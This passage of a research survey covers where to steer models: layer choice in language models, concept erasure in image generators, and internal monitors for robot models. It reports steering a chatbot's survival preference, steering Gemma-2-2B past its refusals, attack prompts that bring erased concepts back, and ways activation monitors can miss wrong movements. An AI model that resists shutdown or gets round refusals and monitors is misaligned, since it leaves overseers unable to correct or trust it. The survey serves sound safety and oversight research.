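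Training takes about 50 seconds per head, or 14 hours for 1,024 heads in sequence, but heads can be trained in parallel. Ranking whole layers takes about three minutes per layer. Zhan and colleagues tested the method on eight models and nine datasets. They report an average relative improvement of 20% over ITI on their main test, TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions.

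REAL's largest improvement over ITI, 81.5%, is mostly due to ITI lowering the model's accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ITI lowered accuracy from 40.2% to 24.5%, while REAL raised it by only 4.2 percentage points, to 44.4%. REAL's gain over the unsteered model was larger in Llama 2 7B, where accuracy was 26.9% without steering, 32.9% with ITI and 39.3% with REAL.

The number of heads also matters, because editing too many can be worse than editing none. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, steering 30 heads with REAL raised accuracy from 28.5% to 40.7%. Steering all 1,024 heads at full strength lowered accuracy to 17.8%.

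For whole layers, the ranking predicted the effects of steering less consistently. Zhan and colleagues tested steering on the same chat model's preference for its own survival. The preference had an average probability of 0.534 without steering. Steering against it at the five top-ranked layers lowered the probability to 0.322, but using the five bottom-ranked layers lowered it almost as much, to 0.355. Steering towards it raised the probability to 0.618 at the top layers but lowered it to 0.490 at the bottom ones. The test used only about 50 questions.

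### Why edits fade

A vector added to the residual stream stays there unless later layers write something that opposes it, but its influence can shrink as the stream grows. An edit of length 12 is 12% of the length of an activation of length 100, but only 4% of one of length 300. Later layers rescale the stream before they read it, so Raj reports each edit's size relative to the typical activation at its layer.

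Later layers can quickly shrink an edit by opposing it. If each one cancels 30% of what remains, an edit of size 10 shrinks to 3.4 after three layers. Adding 10 at each of the four layers instead leaves 25.3 at the last one. Adding all 40 at the first layer would leave only 13.7 and would distort the activation there much more. This could explain why, in *Stories in Space*, steering at one layer faded within a few layers but steering across a range of layers lasted to the output.

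A few layers seem to be enough. In the table of selection methods, going from one layer to two improved the average for every method, but a third layer helped only the first version of TopoSteer, by 0.1 points. An edit at one layer changes the activations at later ones, so scores from the unedited model might no longer apply. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tried adding one layer at a time and recomputing the scores and directions after each edit. This changed LayerNavigator's averages by at most about 0.3 points.

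Strong edits at many layers can make a model's text incoherent. Vogels and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B to answer harmful requests, and compared their method with MERA, which had set its edit strength using a spam-detection task. MERA's edits were more than twice as strong on average, but they changed only 1% of the refusals, compared with 92% for the Vogels method, and one answer ended up repeating the word "here". The perplexity of MERA's text (a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model) was 18.1, compared with 7.9 for the Vogels method.

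McKenzie and colleagues observed that a model can also correct itself partway through a steered answer, but only after some off-topic text has appeared. Most of the selection methods above were developed or tested on a single answer token, which is too short to show such a recovery, so developers also need to check long answers.

### The cost to general ability

A layer that changes the target behaviour strongly may also damage other abilities. After choosing a layer for each behaviour, Raj looked for the edit strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, Raj required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. Raj applied each limit to 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

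| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable edit | Edits that passed again on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

An edit passed again only if it changed the behaviour on new questions and stayed within the budget on all three benchmarks. With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 edits still changed the behaviour, but most exceeded the budget on at least one benchmark. Some of these failures may be due to statistical uncertainty, since even a harmless edit can fail such a strict test.

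Staying within the budget did not protect other abilities. With the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 percentage points on average, although the test used only 64 problems and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%. Nguyen and colleagues found only small changes in accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but MMLU was also one of Raj's three protected benchmarks, so it may not reveal the same kinds of damage.

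Raj also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate free-form answers from 0 to 4. Steering sycophancy worked as intended, with an average rating of 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. For hallucination, the average rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered up or down. Llama 3.1 failed to finish 7 of the 24 answers steered away from refusal and 5 of the 24 steered towards hallucination, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

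Raj chose the layer before measuring general ability, and a different layer might have changed the behaviour as much with less damage to that ability. Developers should therefore measure abilities unrelated to the behaviour while comparing layers.

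## In image generators, is it better to edit the prompt encoding or the image network?

When a prompt asks for an unwanted concept, recent edits to the text encoder stop the generator from drawing it about as well as the best edits to the image network do. The text encoder edits add no computation once they are in place. But the image network can still draw the concept, so it could still appear in a picture if anything other than the prompt can introduce it.

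Concept erasure means removing a concept from an image generator. Suppose an overseer wants Stable Diffusion to stop drawing knives, even when a user asks for "a knife on a table". The overseer can edit the text encoder's output, the outputs of the cross-attention layers that inject this encoding into the denoising network, or h-space, the network's deepest and narrowest point.

| Site | An edit can vary by | What can go around it |
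|---|---|---|
| Text encoder's output | Token of the prompt | A starting image, or a second text encoder |
| Cross-attention outputs | Layer, denoising step and image region | Image information in the other layers |
| h-space | Denoising step and image region | Skip connections, and cross-attention in later layers |

### Editing the cross-attention outputs

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) steers the cross-attention outputs. To find a direction for the cartoon dog Snoopy, it runs the generator on pairs of prompts such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). It averages each layer's output over the whole image, then subtracts the average for the prompt without Snoopy from the average for the prompt with him. It uses 50 pairs for a character and 210 for an abstract concept such as nudity.

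While the generator draws a new picture, each image region has its own cross-attention output c. If s is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

c_new = c − 2(s·c)s, applied only where s·c > 0

For example, if s = (1, 0), a region with c = (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4). The concept's share changes sign, while the rest of the output and the output's total length (5) stay the same. A region with c = (−1, 4) contains none of the concept, so the edit skips it. Without this exception, the region would become (1, 4) and gain some of the concept. In the generator SANA, a detector flagged 91 exposed body parts before the edit, 9 after the edit without the exception, and 2 after the edit with it.

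On a set of 4,703 prompts, most of which tend to produce inappropriate images, CASteer reduced the number of flagged body parts in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images from 646 to 7. AdvUnlearn, which edits the text encoder, left 23. CASteer's images also matched harmless prompts better. Their CLIP score, which uses a model trained on captioned images to measure how well a picture matches a text, was 31.09, compared with 28.14 for AdvUnlearn and 31.34 for the unedited model. However, the 4,703 prompts were not optimised to defeat CASteer, whereas AdvUnlearn was trained to withstand prompts optimised to defeat it.

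The amount of steering has to depend on the region. When Gaintseva and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount of the Snoopy direction everywhere, the CLIP score for Snoopy fell only from 78.5 to about 73, even at the stronger of two settings. When they used s·c to set the amount for each region, the score fell to between 46 and 49.

### Why these edits can do more in principle

Gaintseva and colleagues also prove that edits to cross-attention outputs can produce changes that no edit to the encoding can. Let e be the text encoding and h the list of all cross-attention outputs. For small changes, the two are related approximately by a matrix G:

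change in h = G × change in e

An encoding edit can therefore produce only those changes in h that G can generate. An edit to the outputs can produce any change.

For example, suppose the encoding has two numbers and the cross-attention layers have three outputs, one for each region of the picture. Let the rows of G be (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Changing the encoding by (a, b) then changes the outputs by (2a, b, a + b).

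The overseer wants to remove a knife from the first region and leave the other two alone, which requires the change (−2, 0, 0). To get the first two numbers right, the overseer must set a = −1 and b = 0, but then the third region changes by −1. The closest change that an edit to the encoding can produce is (−1.78, 0.44, −0.44), which leaves a little of the knife and alters both other regions. An edit to the outputs can subtract 2 in the first region without changing the other two.

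Editing the encoding e is as powerful as editing the outputs h only if G can generate every possible change in h, which is unlikely because h is usually much longer than e. So for changes in h of a given size, the best edit to the outputs removes at least as much of the concept as the best edit to the encoding.

The proof treats the network as linear around one particular prompt, so it may not apply to large changes, which erasing a concept may require. Part of the result holds without this assumption. If the encoding affects the picture only through cross-attention, an overseer who could set every cross-attention output could copy the effect of any encoding edit.

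A more serious limit is that the proof compares the best possible edits, and developers do not know which edits those are. CASteer estimates one direction per layer and denoising step from averages, with no guarantee that the resulting edit is close to the best one. The additional edits also help only if some of them remove more of the concept. If the overseer in the example did not mind changing the third region, the encoding edit would be good enough.

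An experiment by Gaintseva and colleagues modestly supports the argument. It compared steering the cross-attention outputs with steering the keys and values, which the network computes directly from the encoding. The table also includes a third edit, from a separate experiment that apparently used the same model. FID here measures how much a set of pictures differs statistically from the unedited model's pictures of Mickey Mouse, so a lower value means less unwanted change.

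| Edit to remove Snoopy | CLIP score for Snoopy | FID for Mickey Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | – |
| Keys and values | 62.8 | 43.5 |
| Cross-attention outputs, last 36 layers | 57.2 | 44.0 |
| Cross-attention outputs, all layers | 48.7 | 68.5 |

Steering all the outputs removed more of Snoopy than steering the keys and values, but it also changed the pictures of Mickey Mouse more. Steering the outputs of only the last 36 layers is a fairer comparison because it caused about as much unwanted change as steering the keys and values, and it still removed more of Snoopy. The experiment did not include an edit to the encoding itself.

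The right layers to steer also depend on the concept. Steering only the last 36 layers removed Van Gogh's style as completely as steering all of them, and disturbed other artists' styles less. It was clearly less effective than steering all layers at removing Snoopy. Steering any single layer had a negligible effect on an angry expression, and steering parts of the network outside cross-attention ruined the pictures.

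### Steering from the encoding or from h-space

A site that allows more edits is not always easier to steer from. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) compared the text encoding with h-space in small generators trained for the study. Each training picture showed one coloured shape partly covering another, with a caption such as "a red triangle behind a green square". There were three shapes and three colours, and the two shapes in a picture always differed in colour, which gave 54 combinations. The full dataset had 1,000 pictures of each combination.

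To steer towards a combination of shapes and colours, the researchers used pictures of it to optimise a vector until the frozen network could remove noise from those pictures well. They added the vector either to the text encoding or to h-space, where they applied the same vector at every denoising step. They counted how many of 100 generated pictures showed exactly the right shapes and colours in the right order, and averaged the results over four models.

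With the full dataset, ordinary prompting and steering from the encoding both succeeded more than 90% of the time. The accuracy of steering from h-space depended heavily on the target. When the starting prompt was "a green triangle behind a red triangle", accuracy fell as more of the four properties (two shapes and two colours) had to change. Targets with two identical shapes were easier to reach than others that required the same number of changes. H-space steering worked best when the starting prompt already described the target.

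The number of values in each vector does not explain this difference, since the h-space vector had 8,192 and the encoding vector only 5,120. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues point out that h-space activations change from one denoising step to the next, while the encoding stays the same. A fixed h-space vector therefore has to work at very different stages of the picture. They also found that combinations requiring a longer h-space vector were harder to reach, but saw no such pattern for the encoding.

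They then removed information from the training data:

- **Rare concepts.** Accuracy fell slowly as a concept became rarer, then sharply once it appeared in fewer than about 1% of pictures. When no training picture had a square in front, prompting failed to produce one, but steering from the encoding succeeded more than half the time.
- **Missing descriptions.** Both kinds of steering beat prompting when captions left out some of the properties. But average accuracy fell below 30% when the captions named fewer than two of the four.
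- **Concepts that always occur together.** In one dataset, the shape at the back was blue whenever it was a circle, and only then. Prompting could not separate the two properties. Steering could to some extent, especially from the encoding.

Prompting worked best when only the target combination was missing from the training data, because other training pictures showed each property in the same position.

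These results favour the encoding over h-space, but they come from very small generators with 3.7 million parameters. The prompt enters these models through cross-attention in the middle of the network, whereas in Stable Diffusion it also enters at later layers, which could bring back what an h-space edit removes. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion, but steered it only from the encoding. Their experiments also measure how well steering can produce a concept, but an overseer usually wants to prevent one.

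### The case for editing the text encoder

If the text encoder gives "a knife on a table" and "a spoon on a table" the same encoding, an image network that receives the prompt only through this encoding cannot distinguish the two prompts.

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, turn this into a bound on the risk that the concept appears:

risk for prompts with the concept ≤ risk for prompts without it + D

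D measures how well the best possible classifier can separate the two groups by their encodings. It is the share of prompts with the concept that the classifier flags, minus the share of prompts without the concept that it flags. If the best classifier flags 60% of knife encodings and 50% of harmless ones, D is 10 percentage points. If knives appear in 1% of pictures from harmless prompts, they can then appear in at most 11% of pictures from knife prompts. The bound holds on average over a given collection of prompts, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for unusual ones.

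Causal tracing also suggests editing the text encoder. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports that Basu and colleagues traced visual attributes, such as style, to the first self-attention layer of Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder. In the U-Net, knowledge of the same attributes is widely spread. However, tracing was almost no help in choosing where to edit facts in language models, so editing the traced layer needs to be tested directly.

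In 2024, Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared the two in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* by applying the same methods to the prompt encoder and the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The existing method ESD retrains a component to steer the generated pictures away from an unwanted concept. Their own method, AdvUnlearn, repeatedly searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains against them, while penalising changes to the pictures for 243 harmless prompts. The table shows how often attack prompts still produced nudity. It also gives FID, which measures the quality of pictures from harmless prompts (lower is better).

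| Method | Component edited | Successful attacks | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Using ESD on the text encoder gave a low attack success rate but severely reduced picture quality. The AdvUnlearn rows are more informative because picture quality is about the same whichever component is edited, and editing the encoder still allowed only a third as many successful attacks as editing the image network. The encoder edit also made pictures match harmless prompts less well, lowering the CLIP score from 0.311 to 0.290.

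An edited encoder can also protect other generators. When Zhang and colleagues moved theirs into Stable Diffusion 1.5 without further training, the share of successful attacks fell from 95.74% to 16.20%. In DreamShaper, a more distantly related model, the share fell only from 90.14% to 61.27%.

### Which part of the encoder to change

With AdvUnlearn, retraining only the first layer, the one identified by tracing, worked well for objects and styles. For nudity, retraining only the first few layers left the model vulnerable, and protection improved as more layers were retrained.

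Lee and colleagues found a similar limit when they pushed the first layers' activations for nudity in random directions. The share of test prompts that produced nudity fell from 24.81% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score for harmless prompts also fell, from 0.310 to 0.187. They attribute the lower score to the early layers holding basic features that many concepts share.

Their method, HiRM, therefore retrains only the first block to control the activations in the last block. The goal is for the last block's encoding of the unwanted concept to match either a random vector or the encoding of a suitable replacement, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh".

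HiRM improved on an earlier edit to the first block mainly at removing nudity. Attack prompts optimised for each edited model succeeded 19.0% of the time against HiRM and 53.5% of the time against the earlier method. The two methods were about equally good at removing styles. The traced layer can therefore be a suitable place to change the weights even for nudity, provided that the training also accounts for what the later layers do.

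In HiRM's results, editing the encoder erased styles more precisely than retraining the U-Net, but the two approaches did about equally well on nudity. With Ediff, which retrains the U-Net, 18.3% of the nudity attacks succeeded and the CLIP score was almost the same as HiRM's. After HiRM erased one style, the model still drew the other styles recognisably 92.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for Ediff.

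TEA uses the bound more directly. It trains a small classifier to distinguish the encodings of 50 explicit prompts from those of five harmless versions of each. At the same time, it trains the encoder to make the two groups indistinguishable while keeping the harmless encodings close to their original values. Training takes five seconds.

The table gives the average success rate of three sets of attack prompts against Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID here compares each model's pictures with those of the unedited model, so the values are not comparable with those for AdvUnlearn above.

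| Method | Component edited | Successful attacks | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.58% | – | 31.45 |
| TEA | Text encoder | 1.14% | 13.96 | 30.72 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 1.38% | 14.37 | 29.17 |
| GLoCE | Image network | 3.10% | 13.98 | 30.16 |
| SalUn | Image network | 4.03% | 36.44 | 28.80 |
| ESD | Image network | 32.62% | 11.96 | 30.55 |

Edits to the image network range from poor to nearly as good as TEA, so the method matters as well as the location. GLoCE adds small modules to the network that activate only when they detect the target concept, which makes generation about 20% slower. The gap between GLoCE and TEA was larger when attackers could use the model's internals to optimise their prompts. In a test on celebrities, one such attack succeeded 38% of the time against GLoCE and 4% against TEA.

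GLoCE did less damage than TEA to images of other people. When Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities with TEA, fewer than 1% of the pictures of them remained recognisable, but recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8% in the unedited model to 82.6%. With GLoCE, recognition of the other celebrities stayed close to the original level, but 5.2% of the pictures of the erased celebrities remained recognisable.

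### What the image network still knows

Retraining the encoder does not change the image network, which will still draw a knife if given the old encoding. A generator may therefore retain a concept even when ordinary prompts fail to produce it, so their failure is only weak evidence that the concept is gone. In the experiments with coloured shapes, prompts could not produce a square in front, but a suitable change to the encoding often could. Farashah and colleagues do not establish how well TEA would withstand further training meant to restore the concept.

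Many generators can also start from a picture instead of pure noise, and a knife in that picture never passes through the text encoder. Gaintseva and colleagues restyle real photographs this way, adding some noise and then removing it while steering. The main tests of HiRM and TEA use only written prompts, so they do not cover picture inputs.

Steering cross-attention outputs probably has the same weakness. These outputs combine values that come only from the text, so if the prompt does not mention a knife, they may contain little for CASteer to remove, even if the starting photograph shows one.

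Retraining the image network may hide a concept without removing it, even though it targets the component that draws the image. After ESD retrained the U-Net, nearly three quarters of the attack prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test still produced nudity, which the network could not have drawn if it had lost the concept.

When a generator has a second text encoder, a request can get around an edit made only to the first. Flux, a newer generator, processes the prompt with both CLIP and a language model called T5. When Lee and colleagues replaced only the CLIP encoder with their edited version, the success rate of one set of attack prompts fell from 88.4% to 37.9%. T5 still received the full request, which may partly explain why some attacks succeeded. A method that retrained Flux's image network reduced the rate to 11.6%. TEA did better than HiRM's partial edit in a similar generator, Stable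 Diffusion 3.5, lowering the average success rate from 42.8% to 7.5%.

Editing both components worked even better in Flux. The table shows the success rate of the same attack prompts when Lee and colleagues combined their edited encoder with three methods that retrain the image network.

| Method for the image network | Alone | With HiRM's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 41.1% | 12.6% |
| Concept ablation | 11.6% | 3.2% |
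| EraseAnything | 29.5% | 3.2% |

The CLIP score for harmless prompts barely changed. On another set of attack prompts, however, adding the encoder to concept ablation raised the attacks' success rate from 3.2% to 4.4%. Combining edits can also harm unrelated concepts. In Stable Diffusion, Lee and colleagues combined an encoder edited to remove nudity with a U-Net edited to remove 50 celebrities. The erased celebrities stayed unrecognisable, but recognition of other celebrities fell from 88.5% to 79.3%.

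Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 process text and image tokens together in shared attention layers. They have no separate cross-attention layers, so CASteer would need changes to work on them. SHIFT, a method from April 2026, steers both the text and image sides in newer transformer-based generators.

For a generator that accepts only text, an overseer can reasonably start by editing the encoder, or all the encoders if there are several. If the generator also accepts pictures, the overseer needs to test the edit with pictures that contain the concept and prompts that do not mention it, because success on written requests is weak evidence that the edit works on pictures.

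## In robot models, which internal connections determine the action?

In three current robot models, one to three neighbouring connections carry much of the information that determines where the arm reaches at the start of a task. The main evidence comes from *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, published in October 2026. The paper aimed to make robot models more efficient, not safer. These connections may also be a good place to monitor or correct a robot, but that is an inference that still needs testing.

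### How the backbone feeds the action expert

In all three models (MolmoBot, MolmoAct2 and π0.5), every layer of the vision-language backbone feeds the action expert. MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 each have 36 of these connections, and π0.5 has 18.

The models also differ in how image and instruction tokens interact. In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, the image tokens come before the instruction and cannot take in information from it. In π0.5, image and instruction tokens can attend to each other.

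### Swapping one connection at a time

The researchers placed 13 pairs of household objects on a table, arranging each pair in two layouts with the objects' positions exchanged. In each of the 26 scenes, they ran the models with requests for each object. They then used activation patching to copy the activations a connection delivered in one run into another run, leaving the backbone unchanged. Both runs started from the same noise, so any change in the movement came from the copied activations.

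To measure the change, they compared three paths of the robot's gripper: the original path o, the path p after the swap, and a reference path r, which the robot takes in the original scene when asked for the other object.

E = ⟨p − o, r − o⟩ / ‖r − o‖²

The numerator multiplies matching coordinates of the two differences and adds the results, and the denominator is the squared length of r − o. If E is 0, the swap did not move the path towards the reference, and if E is 1, it moved the path all the way there.

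For example, suppose each path has two recorded points, in centimetres to the right and forward:

| Path | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Original, to the apple | (−10, 15) | (−20, 30) |
| Reference, to the banana | (10, 15) | (20, 30) |
| After the swap | (−4, 15) | (4, 33) |

The reference differs from the original by (20, 0) and (40, 0), and the swapped path differs from the original by (6, 0) and (24, 3). E is (20×6 + 40×24)/(20² + 40²) = 1,080/2,000 = 0.54. The extra 3 cm forward does not affect E, which measures only movement towards the reference. When the researchers measured displacement in all directions instead, the same connections had the largest effects.

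| Model | E for the best single connection | E for the best three neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Over 0.50 | Nearly 0.70 |
| π0.5 | Over 0.35 | Over 0.70 |
| MolmoAct2 | Nearly 0.30 | Over 0.40 |

Most other single connections had little influence. The researchers call the influential group the action-conditioning interface. In MolmoBot, it is centred on layer 24.

Connections outside the interface also influence the action. Swapping every connection except the strongest ones still moved the arm appreciably towards the other object. If an overseer edited only the interface, these other connections could still affect the arm's movement.

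### Which object, and where it is

The interface could carry to the action expert the layout of the scene, which object to pick up, or where to reach. To distinguish these, the researchers used three kinds of donor run. Suppose the original scene has an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. The table shows where the arm should reach after the swap, depending on what the swapped activations carry.

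| Donor run | Scene layout | Requested object | Target location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: objects exchanged, banana requested | Right | Right | Left |
| B: same scene, banana requested | Left | Right | Right |
| C: objects exchanged, apple requested | Right | Left | Right |

The results match the last column. The values of E above are averages over B and C. In A, no connection or group of three produced a shift larger than 0.022.

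This pattern could also arise if a connection carried both the layout and the object, and the action expert computed the location itself. To rule this out, the researchers swapped only the image tokens, only the noun or only the text at the same depth within the backbone. The shift was at most 0.05 in A, but between 0.42 and 0.88 at the same layers in B and C.

Swaps at earlier layers show how the backbone computes the target location. In early layers, the image tokens carry the layout and the noun's token carries the object's identity. Inserting the noun's activation from a "banana" run sends the arm to wherever the banana is in the current scene. In deeper layers, the text tokens carry the target location, even when both runs have the same words.

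In MolmoAct2, swapping just four text tokens at layer 18 (the noun, the full stop after the task and two instances of "the") produced 89% of the effect of swapping all the text. A few layers later, much of the effect had moved to a special token that marks where the action begins. In π0.5, image tokens also carry the location, probably because they can receive information from the instruction.

These experiments cover only the first moment of each task, with two possible locations. They do not test which connections matter when the robot closes its gripper or puts an object down.

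### Rebuilding the model with fewer connections

The patching results guided a successful redesign of MolmoBot, whereas finding where a language model stores a fact barely helped Hase and colleagues choose a layer to edit. The MolmoBot researchers removed most of the connections, retrained the model and tested it on 1,000 simulated episodes of each of three tasks: picking up an object, placing it somewhere, and placing it next to another object.

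| Connections kept | Training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Released model | 46.9% |
| Layers 23 to 25 | Full robot training | 46.7% |
| Layer 24 | Full robot training | 45.6% |
| Layer 24 | Adapted from the released model | 44.5% |
| Layer 12 | Adapted from the released model | 17.8% |

Keeping 3 of the 36 connections preserved average success over 3,000 episodes. It also cut computation by 33%, partly because the backbone could stop after layer 25.

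The comparison between layers 12 and 24 gave layer 24 an advantage, because both versions started from the released model, which already relied heavily on that layer. The results do not include a layer-12 version with full robot training, or any version that kept a single late layer such as 30. Retraining can also redirect information through the remaining connections, so the original model may have used more than three connections, although the redesign shows that three are enough.

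On a real arm, a version of π0.5 whose action expert could use only layers 14 to 16 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the full version. These trials covered whole tasks, including stacking bowls, so the interface found at a task's first moment can also support its later stages. The restriction reduced computation by only 5%.

### Where words take effect

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied the layers of the action expert in π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and changed the instructions in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions, naming objects absent from the scene, or removing the instruction. They then estimated how restoring the original activations at each layer would change the error in the predicted movement.

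In GR00T, words had most of their effect in roughly the first third of the action expert's 32 layers. In π0.5, the effect was strongest in the earliest layers and in some later ones. Only the later layers fit the band at layers 14 to 16. Wulff and Cangelosi's results give reason not to assume that the narrow interface is in the same position in another model or task. They do not refute the interface, because the two studies used different versions of π0.5 and different measures, and Wulff and Cangelosi changed only the words.

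The map for π0.5 is also less reliable, because Wulff and Cangelosi drew up their full maps with attribution patching, a cheap approximation:

estimated effect = (original activation − changed activation) · gradient

The gradient measures how the error responds to a very small change, so an estimate based on it can be wrong for a larger one. Suppose the error equals a², where a is the activation, and the changed activation is 0 and the original is 2. Restoring the original changes the error by 4, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. When Wulff and Cangelosi compared the estimates with exact patching at selected layers, the correlation was 0.946 in GR00T but only 0.089 in π0.5. Exact patching still supported the general finding that early layers matter.

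In GR00T, swapping words such as "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects on movement but barely changed the overall pattern of activations. A monitor that looks for unusual activations could therefore miss a movement in the wrong direction. Wulff and Cangelosi found no clear mismatch between the changes in movement and activations in π0.5. Naming an object that was not in the scene affected GR00T about as little as using a synonym.

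### Edits that last for a whole task

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested edits over complete tasks, in more than 420,000 episodes with six models. They recorded the action expert's activations during one task and inserted them at every step of another. The override rate is how often the resulting movements resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the current one, excluding near ties.

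| Model | Override rate | Success at the current task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The measure compares two alternatives, and the rates for GR00T and SmolVLA are close to an even split. In these models, the edit reliably stopped the robot from completing its task but did not reliably make it perform the other task. The SmolVLA rate combines edits to the action expert (78.6% override rate) with edits to the backbone (25.6%).

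On a physical arm running π0.5, inserted activations made the robot perform the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random edits of the same size did so in 1 of 48 trials. When Grant and colleagues moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the edited robot still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials, while the unedited robot went to the object.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the model ties its movements to fixed coordinates and that this explains why robots fail when objects move slightly. The evidence is weaker than the perfect score suggests. They replaced the activations for all 50 action tokens at layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action expert, leaving little later computation to adapt the movement to the scene. The edit shows that these late activations largely determine the movement, but not that the unedited model fails to use object positions.

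Running whole episodes also exposed failures that reading the activations alone would have missed. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation with a few features chosen from thousands. One version for π0.5 first averaged the activations over the action tokens. Its reconstructions captured more than 95% of the variation in the activations, but substituting them for the originals lowered task success from 89.9% to 3.3%. In SmolVLA, averaging made almost no difference. A developer therefore has to test an edit by running the robot with it in place, even when the reconstruction seems accurate.

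A probe could also identify the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy when the robot did not follow the prompt. When told not to do a task, π0.5 completed it in 29 of 30 trials. But language does affect the model's actions. On tasks where the scene allowed several goals, removing the instruction lowered success from 92.6% to 5.8%.

In four of the five models that take language, editing the backbone at the instruction's position could restore the right goal without any instruction. Random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. This fits the patching results, in which the backbone computes the target before the action expert produces the movement.

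### Steering a navigation model

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Oliveira Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) steered AwareVLN, a model that guides a robot through buildings. At each step, the model either writes reasoning or chooses an action directly. With a lower, fisheye camera, the share of steps with reasoning fell from 12% to 3%.

The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction between reasoning and acting and added it at one layer for the first output token. The model reasoned in 55% of cases at strength 1 and in all cases at strength 4. Random directions never raised the share above 3%.

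In the real world, success rose from 37.2% without steering to 74.4% with it. However, the robot always tried first without steering, and an operator switched steering on only after it had failed. The steered system therefore had a second chance and could not score lower than the unsteered one. The experiment had no control in which the robot got a second chance without steering, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from steering.

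Oliveira Makowski and colleagues also measured how strongly four navigation models responded to changes in their inputs. The strength of the response did not predict how well the models performed with the changed inputs. CorrectNav's choices changed substantially when the researchers blurred its remembered images, and its success rate fell from 56.0% to 35.8% with 90% of them blurred. AwareVLN's choices changed less, but its success rate fell further, from 58.2% to 15.7%.

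The sensitivity measure comes from *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The method blurs random parts of the camera images and records how much the action changes. π0.5 had lower success rates on tasks where irrelevant regions had more influence, with a correlation of −0.77. Some of the tasks were unfamiliar to the model, which could explain both the greater influence of irrelevant regions and the lower success rates. Each measurement takes about 5.2 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds to predict an action, so the method suits checks before deployment better than live monitoring.

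### Monitoring robots from the inside

Several monitors read the activations of robot models, but the studies of these monitors do not compare the interface with other layers. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares monitors that read the input, the internal activations or the output of π0.5.

Their own monitor is a linear probe on the backbone that predicts what fraction of the task remains. It needs only successful demonstrations for training. If a typical run would have 40% left and the probe predicts 70%, the score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and a high enough score raises an alarm. The table shows how well the monitors distinguished failed from successful episodes in simulation.

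| What the monitors read | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images (two monitors) | 0.874 to 0.881 | 0.661 to 0.667 |
| Internal activations (four monitors) | 0.904 to 0.930 | 0.634 to 0.900 |
| Predicted actions (two monitors) | 0.477 to 0.793 | 0.482 to 0.843 |

The internal monitors did best on the full set of tasks, but one of them did worse than both image monitors on unseen tasks. The monitors use different methods, so the site does not explain all the differences. The progress probe scored 0.909 on all tasks and 0.900 on unseen ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught only 19% of failures by halfway through the episode and 64% by the end.

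On a real arm, the progress probe had the highest overall AUROC for recognising moments after a failure, at 0.78, compared with 0.69 for FAIL-Detect, another internal monitor. But FAIL-Detect had the higher simple average across the six tasks, at 0.76 compared with 0.72. The progress probe scored 0.26 on pouring coffee beans, far worse than chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans may be too small to change the activations much.

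Other monitors read late layers, but their papers don't establish that these layers are the best ones. *SAFE* (2025) uses the final layer, just before the model decodes an action. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues used layer 18 of π0.5 and layer 16 of GR00T N1.7, and acknowledge that they did not compare layers systematically. They trained their probe on the moments before a failure, so it would learn warning signs instead of what a failed attempt looks like. The probe gave the best early detection on unseen tasks in four of six settings. They also paused a robot after an alarm and corrected its movement, but only as a demonstration.

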